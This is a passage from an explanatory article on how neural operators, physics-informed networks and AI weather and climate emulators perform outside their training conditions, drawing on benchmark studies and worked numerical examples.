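| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

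The percentages measure how well a simple linear formula can read each quantity from the network's internal values. With a long history, the network behaved like Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses without explaining them. With only two positions, it came closer to Newton. There is a simple reason for this. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

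so a network that has only the last two positions must work out the acceleration a, or something equivalent, to predict the next one.

The ellipse-fitting networks predicted orbits more accurately because they could average out noise over a hundred positions, while the force-based networks had only two. A developer who chose between them by forecast error would therefore pick the kind without the force law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based networks would cope better with conditions far from their training data, but they did not test this.

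Weather models usually receive only one or two past states, so they have no long history to fit. This may be one reason Pangu-Weather responded sensibly to artificial disturbances. However, two states six hours apart describe the atmosphere much more coarsely than two positions describe a planet's motion.

### Learned solvers under changed conditions

*Partial differential equations* describe fluids, waves and heat by linking changes over time to differences across space. A *neural operator* is a network that learns to map the inputs of such an equation, such as the initial flow, to its solution. One widely used design, the Fourier neural operator (FNO), breaks a field into waves of different lengths and learns how to transform them. FourCastNet builds on this design.

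Viscosity is a convenient condition to change. Lowering it produces finer eddies and raises the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is a typical speed, L a typical length and ν the viscosity. Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, trained networks on two-dimensional flow at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at 10,000, with the equation otherwise unchanged. Each forecast covered ten steps. In the table, 100 per cent is the error of predicting zero everywhere.

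| Method | Error at ten times the Reynolds number |
|---|---|
| Assume that nothing changes | 61.1% |
| FNO | 46.7% |
| Find the most similar training state and copy what came next | 41.0% |
| The same idea, with a learned measure of similarity and copying only the change | 38.3% |
| U-Net (a network that combines coarse and fine detail) | 34.7% |

Copying from old simulations was more accurate than a trained neural operator. The U-Net did best, but its error was much higher at a new viscosity than within the training range. Training one U-Net five times longer cut its error within the training range from 3.3 to 1.5 per cent but left its error at the new viscosity unchanged at 33.9 per cent. Shi did not tune the designs equally, and the U-Net had about 17 times as many parameters as the Fourier neural operator, so architecture alone may not explain the gap between them.

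Shi also tested what carries over from one viscosity to the other. When the matching used the true current state at each step instead of the forecast one, the copied changes had roughly the right direction but only 41 per cent of the right size. Weather forecasts that place a storm correctly but make it too weak have a similar error. Rescaling the FNO's output by the best possible factor barely reduced its errors, so they were not mainly errors of size.

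A larger pretrained model also loses accuracy outside its training range. *ECHO*, the model in *Efficient Generative Transformer Operators For Million-Point PDEs* (2025), was trained on flows with viscosities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Its error was 11.7 per cent in that range and 33.9 per cent for viscosities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, where the initial flows also differed. The error nearly tripled, so the paper's description of this result as "strong zero-shot transfer" is generous. Light fine-tuning on a few flows from the new range reduced the error to 11.2 per cent, so the network could evidently represent such flows but had not been trained on any.

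### Why a ratio of errors can mislead

The broadest of these benchmarks is by Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, who trained 750 networks: fifty copies of three designs on each of five equations. Besides the FNO, the designs were DeepONet, which uses separate networks for the input and for the location of the answer, and CNO, which combines information from neighbouring points at several scales. Shikhman divided the worst error under each change of conditions by the ordinary error:

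| Equation and change | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow, lower viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Fluid flow, longer forecast | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger waves, stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Poisson's equation, different grid resolution | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| Option prices (Black–Scholes), new type of contract | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |

The FNO had the lowest ordinary error on all five equations, but it was often not the most robust. No design was consistently the most robust, so a good result on one equation is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

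The ratios need to be read alongside the errors themselves. A network with an error of 20 per cent everywhere has a perfect ratio of 1, while one whose error rises from 1 to 4 per cent has a ratio of 4 but is more accurate in both situations. CNO's stability on Poisson's equation came with the highest ordinary error of the three. Shi's longer-trained U-Net would also look worse by this measure, because its ratio rose from about 10 to 23 only because its error within the training regime fell.

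This may partly explain why lower viscosity seems harmless in Shikhman's test and very harmful in Shi's. Shikhman's networks also received the viscosity as an input, while Shi's were trained at a single viscosity and had to infer the value from ten frames of the flow. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

Long forecasts were a problem for every design on fluid flow. If a network makes an error of at most ε per step, and a step multiplies existing differences by at most L, then after m steps the error is at most

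ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵐ⁻¹)

For ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the limit is 0.10 if L = 1 and about 0.26 if L = 1.2. The formula assumes ε is the same for every state the forecast reaches. But ε can increase once accumulated errors carry the forecast into states unlike the training data, so a forecast that starts in familiar conditions may still end in extrapolation.

### New starting states and new examples

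Changing the starting state while keeping the equation fixed is closer to asking a weather model to forecast an unusual day. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, trained a U-Net on at most 100 simulations per system and report that it copes qualitatively with new families of starting patterns. However, they rescaled every simulation to run from −1 to 1, using its own lowest and highest values over all time steps. The network therefore never received a value larger than those in its training data, so the test does not cover new extremes.

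Extrapolation also depends on the spatial scales of the new conditions. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) describes learned solvers as brittle when the driving force acts mainly at wavelengths that training barely covered, even if their ordinary test scores are excellent.

Some networks receive a few solved examples of the new problem as part of their input, as a language model can in its prompt. The model in *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trained on eight families of equations with a coefficient between 0.5 and 2, and stayed accurate for values outside that range without retraining. Its accuracy depended heavily on the examples: on unseen equations within the range, its error was 3.7 per cent with five correct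 examples and 11.5 per cent with examples from a different equation of the same family.

This is a success, but the solved examples give the network information about the new conditions, and a weather service has no such examples of an unprecedented storm. Even with examples, the approach has limits. *Generalization Limits of In-Context Operator Networks for Higher-Order Partial Differential Equations* (2026) found that a similar network's errors were about ten times as large on equations unlike those in training, and that the network kept the broad pattern but lost local features.

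### When training on the equation fails

Unlike these networks, which all learned from solutions, a *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) learns from the equation itself. It takes a position x and a time t and returns the solution u there. Training penalises the network for violating the equation at many chosen points and for any mismatch with the starting and boundary conditions. The method often needs no simulated data.

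It can fail on problems with solutions simple enough to write down. Two standard examples are

convection: ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

reaction: ∂u/∂t = ρu(1 − u)

The first moves a pattern along at speed β without changing its shape. The second makes u grow towards 1 at every point. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) studied such cases in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. Shikhman summarises their finding as an optimisation difficulty, in which the network could represent the solution but training did not find it.

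*Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) reports that a standard PINN had a relative error of 57 per cent for convection with β = 30 and 98 per cent for the reaction with ρ = 5. The reaction error is close to the 100 per cent error of the solution u = 0, which satisfies the equation exactly and violates only the starting condition. Training may settle near this solution because moving away from it at first increases the violation of the equation. A variant designed for whole families of equations reduced the errors to 9 and 2 per cent respectively.

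The clearest evidence that optimisation is the cause comes from *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022). The study used a small network with four hidden layers and a problem in which a fluid carries a substance along faster than the substance spreads. The network reproduced the solution when it was trained on the solution's values, but failed when it was trained on the equation instead.

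These failures all occurred at places and times where training enforced the equation, so they are not failures to extrapolate and don't show what happens outside that region.

### Knowing the equation only where it was enforced

The x² example shows why the equation may not help outside the training range either. The function satisfies dy/dx = 2x, with y = 0 at x = 0. Suppose a network is trained on this equation at points between −1 and 1 and learns the exact solution there. Beyond x = 1, it can still continue as a straight line with slope 2. At x = 3 the slope should be 6, so the network violates the equation by 4, but training doesn't penalise this because it includes no points there.

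Fesser and Qiu (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied how physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) perform outside the domain they were trained on, as when a forecast continues to later times. Once a network fitted the training domain almost perfectly, neither a larger network nor more training points improved its extrapolation. For some equations, PINNs did nearly as well outside the domain as inside. Fine detail in the solution did not cause poor extrapolation, although researchers had often suspected that it did. Transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned on other problems, reduced extrapolation errors by up to 82 per cent, depending on the equation.

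A more direct remedy is to enforce the equation again on the new problem. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, do this with a method called NOVA:

1. Train many candidate networks briefly on a set of known problems.
2. For each new problem, keep everything except the last layer fixed.
3. Calculate the last layer's weights so that the output satisfies the equation and the starting and boundary conditions as closely as possible.
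4. Select the network design for which this works best on validation problems.

Step 3 needs no lengthy retraining because the last layer only adds up quantities that the earlier layers compute. Wei and colleagues tested NOVA on two reacting, spreading chemicals. The training problems started from random noise and the new ones from geometric patterns. NOVA's error rose from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of an FNO and a U-Net rose by orders of magnitude. The design with the lowest training error did much worse than the one NOVA selected, which fits Shi's finding that a better fit to the training regime doesn't necessarily help outside it.

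The comparison is uneven because NOVA receives the governing equation of each test problem and the other two networks do not. NOVA is better thought of as a numerical solver with learned building blocks. The result shows that a method can avoid much of the failure by applying a known equation in the new conditions. For the atmosphere, this remedy is limited to processes whose equations are known.

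### Weak baselines

Learned solvers are attractive mainly for their speed, which is often overstated. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method on a fluid equation, and found that 60 had compared the network with a weak baseline. They also found widespread signs that researchers publish good results more readily than bad ones.

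A baseline can be weak because it is more accurate than necessary. Suppose a network solves a problem in 1 second with an error of 1 per cent, and a standard solver takes 100 seconds with an error of 0.01 per cent. The network is a hundred times faster than that run, but if the solver can reach an error of 1 per cent in 2 seconds on a coarser grid, the network is only twice as fast at equal accuracy. The coarse solver would also keep working when the viscosity changes, although its errors would grow as the eddies became finer. Few engineers would accept the losses that Shi measured in exchange for a twofold gain in speed.

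This criticism applies less to weather forecasting, where machine-learned models are usually compared with ECMWF's operational system and the reduction in computing is far larger. Publication bias is harder to dismiss, because most of the remedies described here were reported by the people who invented them, and unsuccessful attempts at extrapolation are probably under-reported.

### Emulators that beat their own training data

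In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) found that networks trained only on a low-quality solver can be more accurate than that solver. On several equations, the networks came closer to a high-quality reference than the solver did, because their errors accumulated more favourably over many steps.

In an invented example, all waves truly travel at speed 1, but a coarse solver moves long waves at 0.99 and short waves at 0.8. A network that can represent only one speed for all waves is trained on the solver's long waves and learns 0.99. When given short waves, which were not in its training data, it also moves them at 0.99, much closer to the true speed than the solver's 0.8. The network extrapolates well because its restriction to a single speed happens to match the true law. The same restriction would cause errors in a system where short waves travel more slowly than long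 ones.

Koehler and Thuerey limit their claim to specific regimes, but it does mean that a network will not necessarily reproduce a flaw in its training data, such as ERA5's weak cyclones, at full strength. However, the cyclones forecast by FGN and GenCast did stay close to ERA5's.

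## Whether learned models hold in a climate they were not trained on

In a warmer climate, a learned model's slight drift towards its training climate hardly matters for a weather forecast but can ruin a climate simulation. A forecast runs for only a few days from a starting state that already contains most of the warmth. A climate emulator runs for years, long after the effect of its starting state has faded, so only the prescribed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide can keep it at the right temperature.

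### Learned cloud schemes in a warmer world

The first clear failures came from climate models in which only clouds and convection were learned. Around 2018, researchers began replacing the approximate formulas for these processes with functions fitted to simulations. In *Using Machine Learning to Parameterize Moist Convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It did badly in a much warmer climate when trained only on the control climate, but did well when trained on both. A random forest can only return averages of its training outputs, so it can't predict values beyond their range, a limit that the learned weather models don't have.

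*Deep learning to represent subgrid processes in climate models* (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018) describes a neural network that failed when the sea was 4 °C warmer than in its training data. After training on both climates, the network also worked in those in between, but this shows only that it could interpolate.

Water vapour is one reason why warming is hard on a fitted function. The saturation vapour pressure, which measures the most water vapour air can hold, nearly doubles with every 10 °C. Suppose a model knows its values at 10, 20 and 30 °C and fits a quadratic curve through them:

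e(T) = 23.4 + 1.505 × (T − 20) + 0.0395 × (T − 20)²

| Temperature | True value | Quadratic curve | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 12.3 hPa | 12.3 hPa | 0 |
| 20 °C | 23.4 hPa | 23.4 hPa | 0 |
| 30 °C | 42.4 hPa | 42.4 hPa | 0 |
| 40 °C | 73.8 hPa | 69.3 hPa | −6% |
| 50 °C | 123.4 hPa | 104.1 hPa | −16% |

The curve's error is at most about 1 per cent between 10 and 30 °C, so no test within that range would reveal the problem.

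Developers can avoid part of this problem by changing the inputs, for example from vapour pressure to relative humidity, which is the vapour pressure divided by its saturation value. Air at 40 °C and 60 per cent relative humidity has a vapour pressure of 44.3 hPa, more than any air at 30 °C can hold. That pressure is outside the training data of a network trained only on air up to 30 °C, but a relative humidity of 0.6 is not. The known formula for saturation vapour pressure accounts for its steep increase with temperature before the network runs, much as supplying the gravity terms did for the orbiting bodies in the previous section.

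Relative humidity alone doesn't give the network enough information, though. Saturated air, at 100 per cent relative humidity, loses 19 hPa of vapour pressure when it cools from 30 to 20 °C but 31.4 hPa when it cools from 40 to 30 °C. The network therefore also needs information about temperature, which moves outside the training range as the climate warms.

Beucler and colleagues changed several inputs at once in *Climate-invariant machine learning* (2024). Besides using relative humidity, they replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant a rising parcel of air would be, because buoyancy determines whether a cloud grows and its range shifts much less with warming than temperature's does. They report that networks with such inputs stayed accurate across climates in data from three atmospheric models. These tests covered only single predictions, and a network that passes them can still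 fail inside a climate model, where its errors feed back into its inputs.

### A few days from a warmer start

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) report the most direct test of complete weather models in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*. They ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of ECMWF's AIFS without retraining, starting a ten-day forecast on every day of three years. The year 1955, from ERA5, stood in for the pre-industrial climate and was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, which represented the present. The warmer climate was the year 2049 in a simulation with a 9 km version of the IFS coupled to an ocean model, and it was about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. None of the three models had been trained on a climate that warm.

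All three produced skilful forecasts in every climate. Their temperature errors were about as large in 2049 as in 2023, and somewhat larger in 1955. AIFS had lower errors in 2049 than in 2023 over the first two forecast days. Rackow and colleagues suspect that the choice of reference helped, because the 2049 weather came from a version of the IFS, and AIFS and GraphCast had been fine-tuned on IFS data.

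The global average temperature, however, drifted:

| | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 0.3 °C warmer after 10 days | Very little drift | Cools by 0.04 °C a day |
| GraphCast | 0.3 °C warmer after 10 days | Very little drift | Very little drift |
| Pangu-Weather | Cools by 0.03 °C a day | Cools by 0.03 °C a day | Cools by 0.07 °C a day |

AIFS moved towards its training climate, warming in a colder climate and cooling in a warmer one. Pangu-Weather is less clear because it cooled in every climate, including the one already colder than its training climate. Its additional cooling in 2049 was 0.04 °C a day, the same as that of AIFS. GraphCast's average temperature stayed stable because its erroneous cooling over land cancelled its erroneous warming over the tropical oceans.

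Over land, all three models drifted in a pattern that resembled the difference between 2023 and 2049, which supports the idea that they are pulled towards the present. Part of the drift arose more simply, because sea ice was not among their variables. All three cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea near Antarctica, where the simulation had lost its sea ice by 2049, because they had no direct information that the surface was now open water.

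A drift of 0.04 °C a day adds up to 0.4 °C over a ten-day forecast, which is small next to ordinary forecast errors. If it continued at that rate, it would erase the 1.5 °C of warming in less than six weeks. Good ten-day forecasts from a warmer state are therefore weak evidence that a model could simulate a warmer climate. The warming also required only modest extrapolation. It was much smaller than the difference between a mild day and a cold one, so most places in 2049 still had temperatures that appeared somewhere in the training data.

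### A climate from fifteen years ago

The real climate has already warmed enough for a similar test on observed weather. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined land temperatures in the northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025, as forecast by Pangu-Weather and a later version of FourCastNet. The middle of both models' training periods lies about 25 years earlier. Compared with ERA5, the forecasts were too cold:

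| | Average bias, 2 days ahead | Average bias, 9 days ahead | Hottest 10% of forecasts, 9 days ahead | Coldest 10% of forecasts, 9 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.35 °C | −0.45 °C | −0.91 °C | Close to 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 °C | −0.07 °C | −0.34 °C | +0.12 °C |

The forecast temperatures most resembled those from 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models were trained on too few examples of modern heat. The training data had two to three times as many temperatures at or below the 10th percentile of recent values as at or above the 90th.

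Smoothing could produce the same contrast. Suppose FourCastNet's forecasts are 0.45 °C too cold everywhere, and averaging over possible outcomes also pulls hot and cold values 0.45 °C towards the middle. The hottest tenth would then be 0.90 °C too cold and the coldest tenth would be unbiased, which is almost exactly what Landsberg and Barnes found. They did not make this calculation, and it does not explain the overall cold bias, but it shows that the larger error in the hot tail need not come from a shortage of hot examples.

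The overall bias may also have more than one source. The forecasts started from the American weather service's analysis, but both models were trained on ERA5 and the study scored them against ERA5. A constant temperature offset between the two datasets would look like a forecast bias at day two. Pangu-Weather's bias also shrank between day two and day nine, although a pull towards an older climate should make it grow.

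The same study tested the climate emulator ACE2 on 1996–2010, years its developers had left out of training. ACE2 was 0.35 °C too cold, and again its winters resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Its training data ran from 1940 to 2022 with gaps and included warmer years than the test period, and it received the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, so its cold bias cannot come from a climate beyond its training range. The average year in its training data was about 1975, and the errors were largest in the regions and seasons that have warmed most since then. This pattern fits a bias towards the average training climate better than a failure to extrapolate beyond the training data.

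### Decades over warmer seas

Long runs are the harder test, and in the standard design researchers prescribe the sea temperatures while the model simulates the atmosphere above them. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models from six groups in this way. Developers could train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated 1979 to 2024 five times, so the last ten years served as a test. The groups also simulated the same period with sea surface temperatures raised everywhere by 2 °C and by 4 °C, conditions unlike any in the models' training data.

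The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. It has risen so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when events such as the major El Niños happened.

On the historical climate the learned models did well. Most had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, though nobody had tuned that model to ERA5. They also reproduced the effects of El Niño. Over the warmer seas they disagreed:

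| Model | Recent warming, 2015–2024 | Air over the ocean, sea 4 °C warmer | Air over land, sea 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Captured fairly well | Warms about as much as the sea | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM (University of Washington and NVIDIA) | Captured fairly well | Warms about as much as the sea | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | Warms | Warms, but without the extra warming |
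| ACE2.1 | Too weak | Warms too little | Cools |
| cBottle (NVIDIA) | Too weak | Warms too little | Cools |
| MD-1.5 (University of Maryland) | Too weak | Warms too little | Cools |

In physics-based models, warmer seas also warm the land, and the land warms more than the ocean, so cooling over land is implausible. Rainfall was less of a problem, at least in its broad pattern, because most of the learned models that predict it matched GFDL-CM4 in showing more rain in the tropical rain belts.

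NeuralGCM's result is the best evidence so far that a hybrid model, which solves the equations of large-scale flow, can respond sensibly to a sea warmer than any in its training data. But DLESyM, a purely learned model with only a few variables, did about as well, so solving those equations was evidently not necessary.

The set-up may have helped DLESyM. Sea temperature has no value over land, so DLESyM's developers filled the gap by interpolating from the nearest oceans. The 4 °C warming was added to those values too, so the network received warmer input over land directly. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 received fixed values over land even as the sea warmed, so their inputs may have resembled a cool continent beside a hot ocean. Henn and colleagues doubt that this explains everything. ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM both avoid filler values by merging sea and land temperatures, yet one cooled over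 land while the other warmed.

The models that reproduced the warming of the past decade also warmed over land in the experiment. With so few models, this could be chance, and the grouping is rough. If the pattern held up, a test on the recent past would help screen models before anyone ran them in a much warmer climate.

### Two causes that always rose together

Why would an emulator cool the land when the sea warms? For ACE2, Clark and colleagues blame the link between warm seas and high carbon dioxide in its training data. Their argument is easiest to follow with one equation. Suppose a network predicts the change in air temperature as

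change = a × S + b × C

where S is the warming of the sea in °C and C is the rise in carbon dioxide, in units chosen so that one unit came with each degree of sea warming in the training data. If the air also warmed by one degree each time, every pair with a + b = 1 fits the data equally well. With the sea temperature prescribed, carbon dioxide has little direct effect on the air near the surface, so the right answer is close to a = 1 and b = 0. Training on these data alone cannot find it.

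| Experiment | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0.4, b = 0.6 | a = −0.1, b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 1, as in training | 1 °C | 1 °C | 1 °C |
| Sea 4 °C warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged | 4 °C | 1.6 °C | −0.4 °C |
| Carbon dioxide up by 4 units, sea unchanged | 0 °C | 2.4 °C | 4.4 °C |

The earlier versions of ACE2 failed in ways that match the wrong columns. When the version trained on historical simulations from the physics-based model SHiELD was given observed sea temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, it simulated a global temperature rise of only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020. With the sea 4 °C warmer, it simulated too little warming in the air above the ocean, and cooling over land. ACE2-SOM, the version with a simple ocean, also responded much too fast to quadrupled carbon dioxide, as described earlier.

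Clark and colleagues trained their successor model partly on the simulations described earlier, in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide vary independently. When the sea was 4 °C warmer, the model's pattern of air temperature change differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22 °C (root mean square). It also reproduced the changes in winds, the heaviest daily rainfall and the radiation leaving the Earth. After carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, it followed SHiELD to the new equilibrium over ten years, whereas a version trained without those simulations had not reached the right climate by the end. The successor needed about a quarter fewer training samples than either of its predecessors.

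The model succeeded because its training data covered these conditions, not because it extrapolated. In the added simulations the sea warmed by up to 5 °C, at carbon dioxide levels from a quarter of the recent concentration to sixteen times as much. The test with a sea 4 °C warmer lies inside that range. So does another test, with three times the recent carbon dioxide, since the model had trained on two and four times the recent level.

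In the comparison by Henn and colleagues, ACE2.1 still cooled the land, although carbon dioxide was not among its inputs. Confusion between the effects of carbon dioxide and those of the sea therefore cannot be the full explanation. Another contributor may be the weakness that Mahesh and colleagues suspected in ACE, a poor response to nearly uniform changes, since the oceans in ERA5 never all warm equally. Leaving carbon dioxide out also led ACE2.1 to underestimate the historical warming. An earlier ACE2 that included it captured that warming, but apparently partly for the wrong reason.

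### Matching the statistics without the response

Developers usually check a climate emulator by comparing its averages and variability with those of the data. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* warns that an emulator can pass such checks and still respond wrongly to a change in outside conditions. A simple system makes the reason clear. Let x be a temperature anomaly that fades a little at each step while random weather disturbs it:

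x(t + 1) = r × x(t) + noise + f

The average of x is zero when f = 0, and a constant push f shifts it by f / (1 − r). Suppose the true system has r = 0.99 and an emulator has learned r = 0.98, with its noise adjusted so that x varies as much as it does in the true system.

| | True system | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average of x without a push | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of x without a push | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error of a one-step forecast | 0.0199 | 0.0200 |
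| Shift in the average for f = 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The emulator has the right average and variability, and its one-step forecasts are only half a per cent worse than perfect, but its response to the push is half what it should be. The error would show up in a long record, because anomalies fade twice as fast in the emulator. It would not show up in the training objective or a comparison of averages. The problem is worst in slow systems, where r is close to 1 and a tiny error in it changes the response greatly.

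Most learned climate models train on forecasts of a few days at most. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that a lower forecast error does not guarantee a smaller climate bias or a better forced response. It also describes a good simulation of recent decades as necessary but insufficient.

### An ocean under a different orbit

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested an emulator of the ocean, one of those slow systems, on a past climate instead of a warmer one. They trained the network on almost 300 years of a simulation with the physics-based model CESM2 under constant pre-industrial conditions. The network predicts temperature and salinity at all depths a month ahead from the ocean's present state, the heat and wind stress at the surface, and the incoming sunlight.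 Subel and Zanna then gave it surface conditions from a CESM2 simulation of the mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago, when differences in Earth's orbit changed the timing and strength of the seasons.

Warming produces both values outside the training range and new combinations of familiar values. Testing a model on the mid-Holocene largely isolates the effect of the new combinations. At most 0.01 per cent of mid-Holocene temperatures or salinities in any region fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7 per cent in a simulation with rising carbon dioxide.

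| Change from the pre-industrial to the mid-Holocene climate | Correlation with CESM2 | Size of the response relative to CESM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal cycle in the upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 66% |
| Long-term temperature, upper 1,000 m of the tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 73% |
| Long-term temperature, upper 1,000 m of the whole Pacific | 0.44 | 62% |
| Long-term temperature worldwide, average of 200–1,000 m | 0.01 | – |

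The emulator correctly predicted the pattern of the seasons in the new climate but underestimated how much they changed. Its seasonal range was almost exactly right in the climate it was trained on, so the error appeared only when conditions changed. It also failed to reproduce the slow cooling that spread through the ocean below 200 m in CESM2.

Subel and Zanna tested how much the emulator's success depended on information about the ocean by comparing it with a network of the same design that received only the surface conditions, not the state of the ocean. For the seasonal change below the surface, that network reached a correlation of only 0.27, so the emulator's representation of the ocean mattered there. For the long-term change in the tropical Pacific, the network reached 0.77 and outperformed the emulator, although its response was weaker and too shallow over the Pacific as a whole.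 The surface heat flux from CESM2 already depends on how CESM2's ocean responded, so the input contained some information about the response being predicted. An emulator coupled to its own atmosphere would not have that information.

The emulator's skill on the mid-Holocene also changed during training, in ways its ordinary error did not predict. The skill of the emulator trained on the pre-industrial climate declined late in training, so Subel and Zanna report an earlier version. A developer without the mid-Holocene simulation could not have known to choose that version. Across the versions before the decline, the correlation for the whole Pacific ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, and the version they report was not the best of these.

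### What can stand in for an unobserved future

A ten-day forecast can be checked after ten days. Climate projections reach too far ahead to verify directly, as *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) points out, so researchers have to rely on simulations that differ from one another.

Recent years left out of training are the only reference made up of real weather. They differ from the training years by only a few tenths of a degree, and natural variability can obscure the trend over a period as short as ten years. Henn and colleagues also note that observations poorly constrain some of ERA5's climate trends.

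Physics-based simulations allow tests with larger changes, but what those tests measure depends on how the emulator was trained. When an emulator is trained on the same physics-based model it is tested against, as Clark and colleagues' was, there is an exact right answer, and the test measures how well the emulator copies that model, including its biases. An emulator trained on ERA5 has no such answer to match, so Henn and colleagues could only judge whether the response was plausible by comparing it with GFDL-CM4, for which they had the 4 °C experiment but not the 2 °C one. NeuralGCM could differ from GFDL-CM4 in some region and be closer to the truth. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) uses several physics-based models as the reference, which at least gives an idea of how much plausible answers differ.

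The clearest test of extrapolation would be to train an emulator only on a physics-based model's present climate and then compare the two in a warmer one. The older ACE2 has in effect been tested this way, since it was trained on SHiELD's historical simulations and failed to match SHiELD over a warmer sea. Clark and colleagues suggest running the same kind of experiment on designs that responded better in Henn and colleagues' comparison, such as DLESyM, with both sea temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs. Until that is done, it will be unclear whether those models have learned how the atmosphere responds to warmer seas or only produce a response that looks right.
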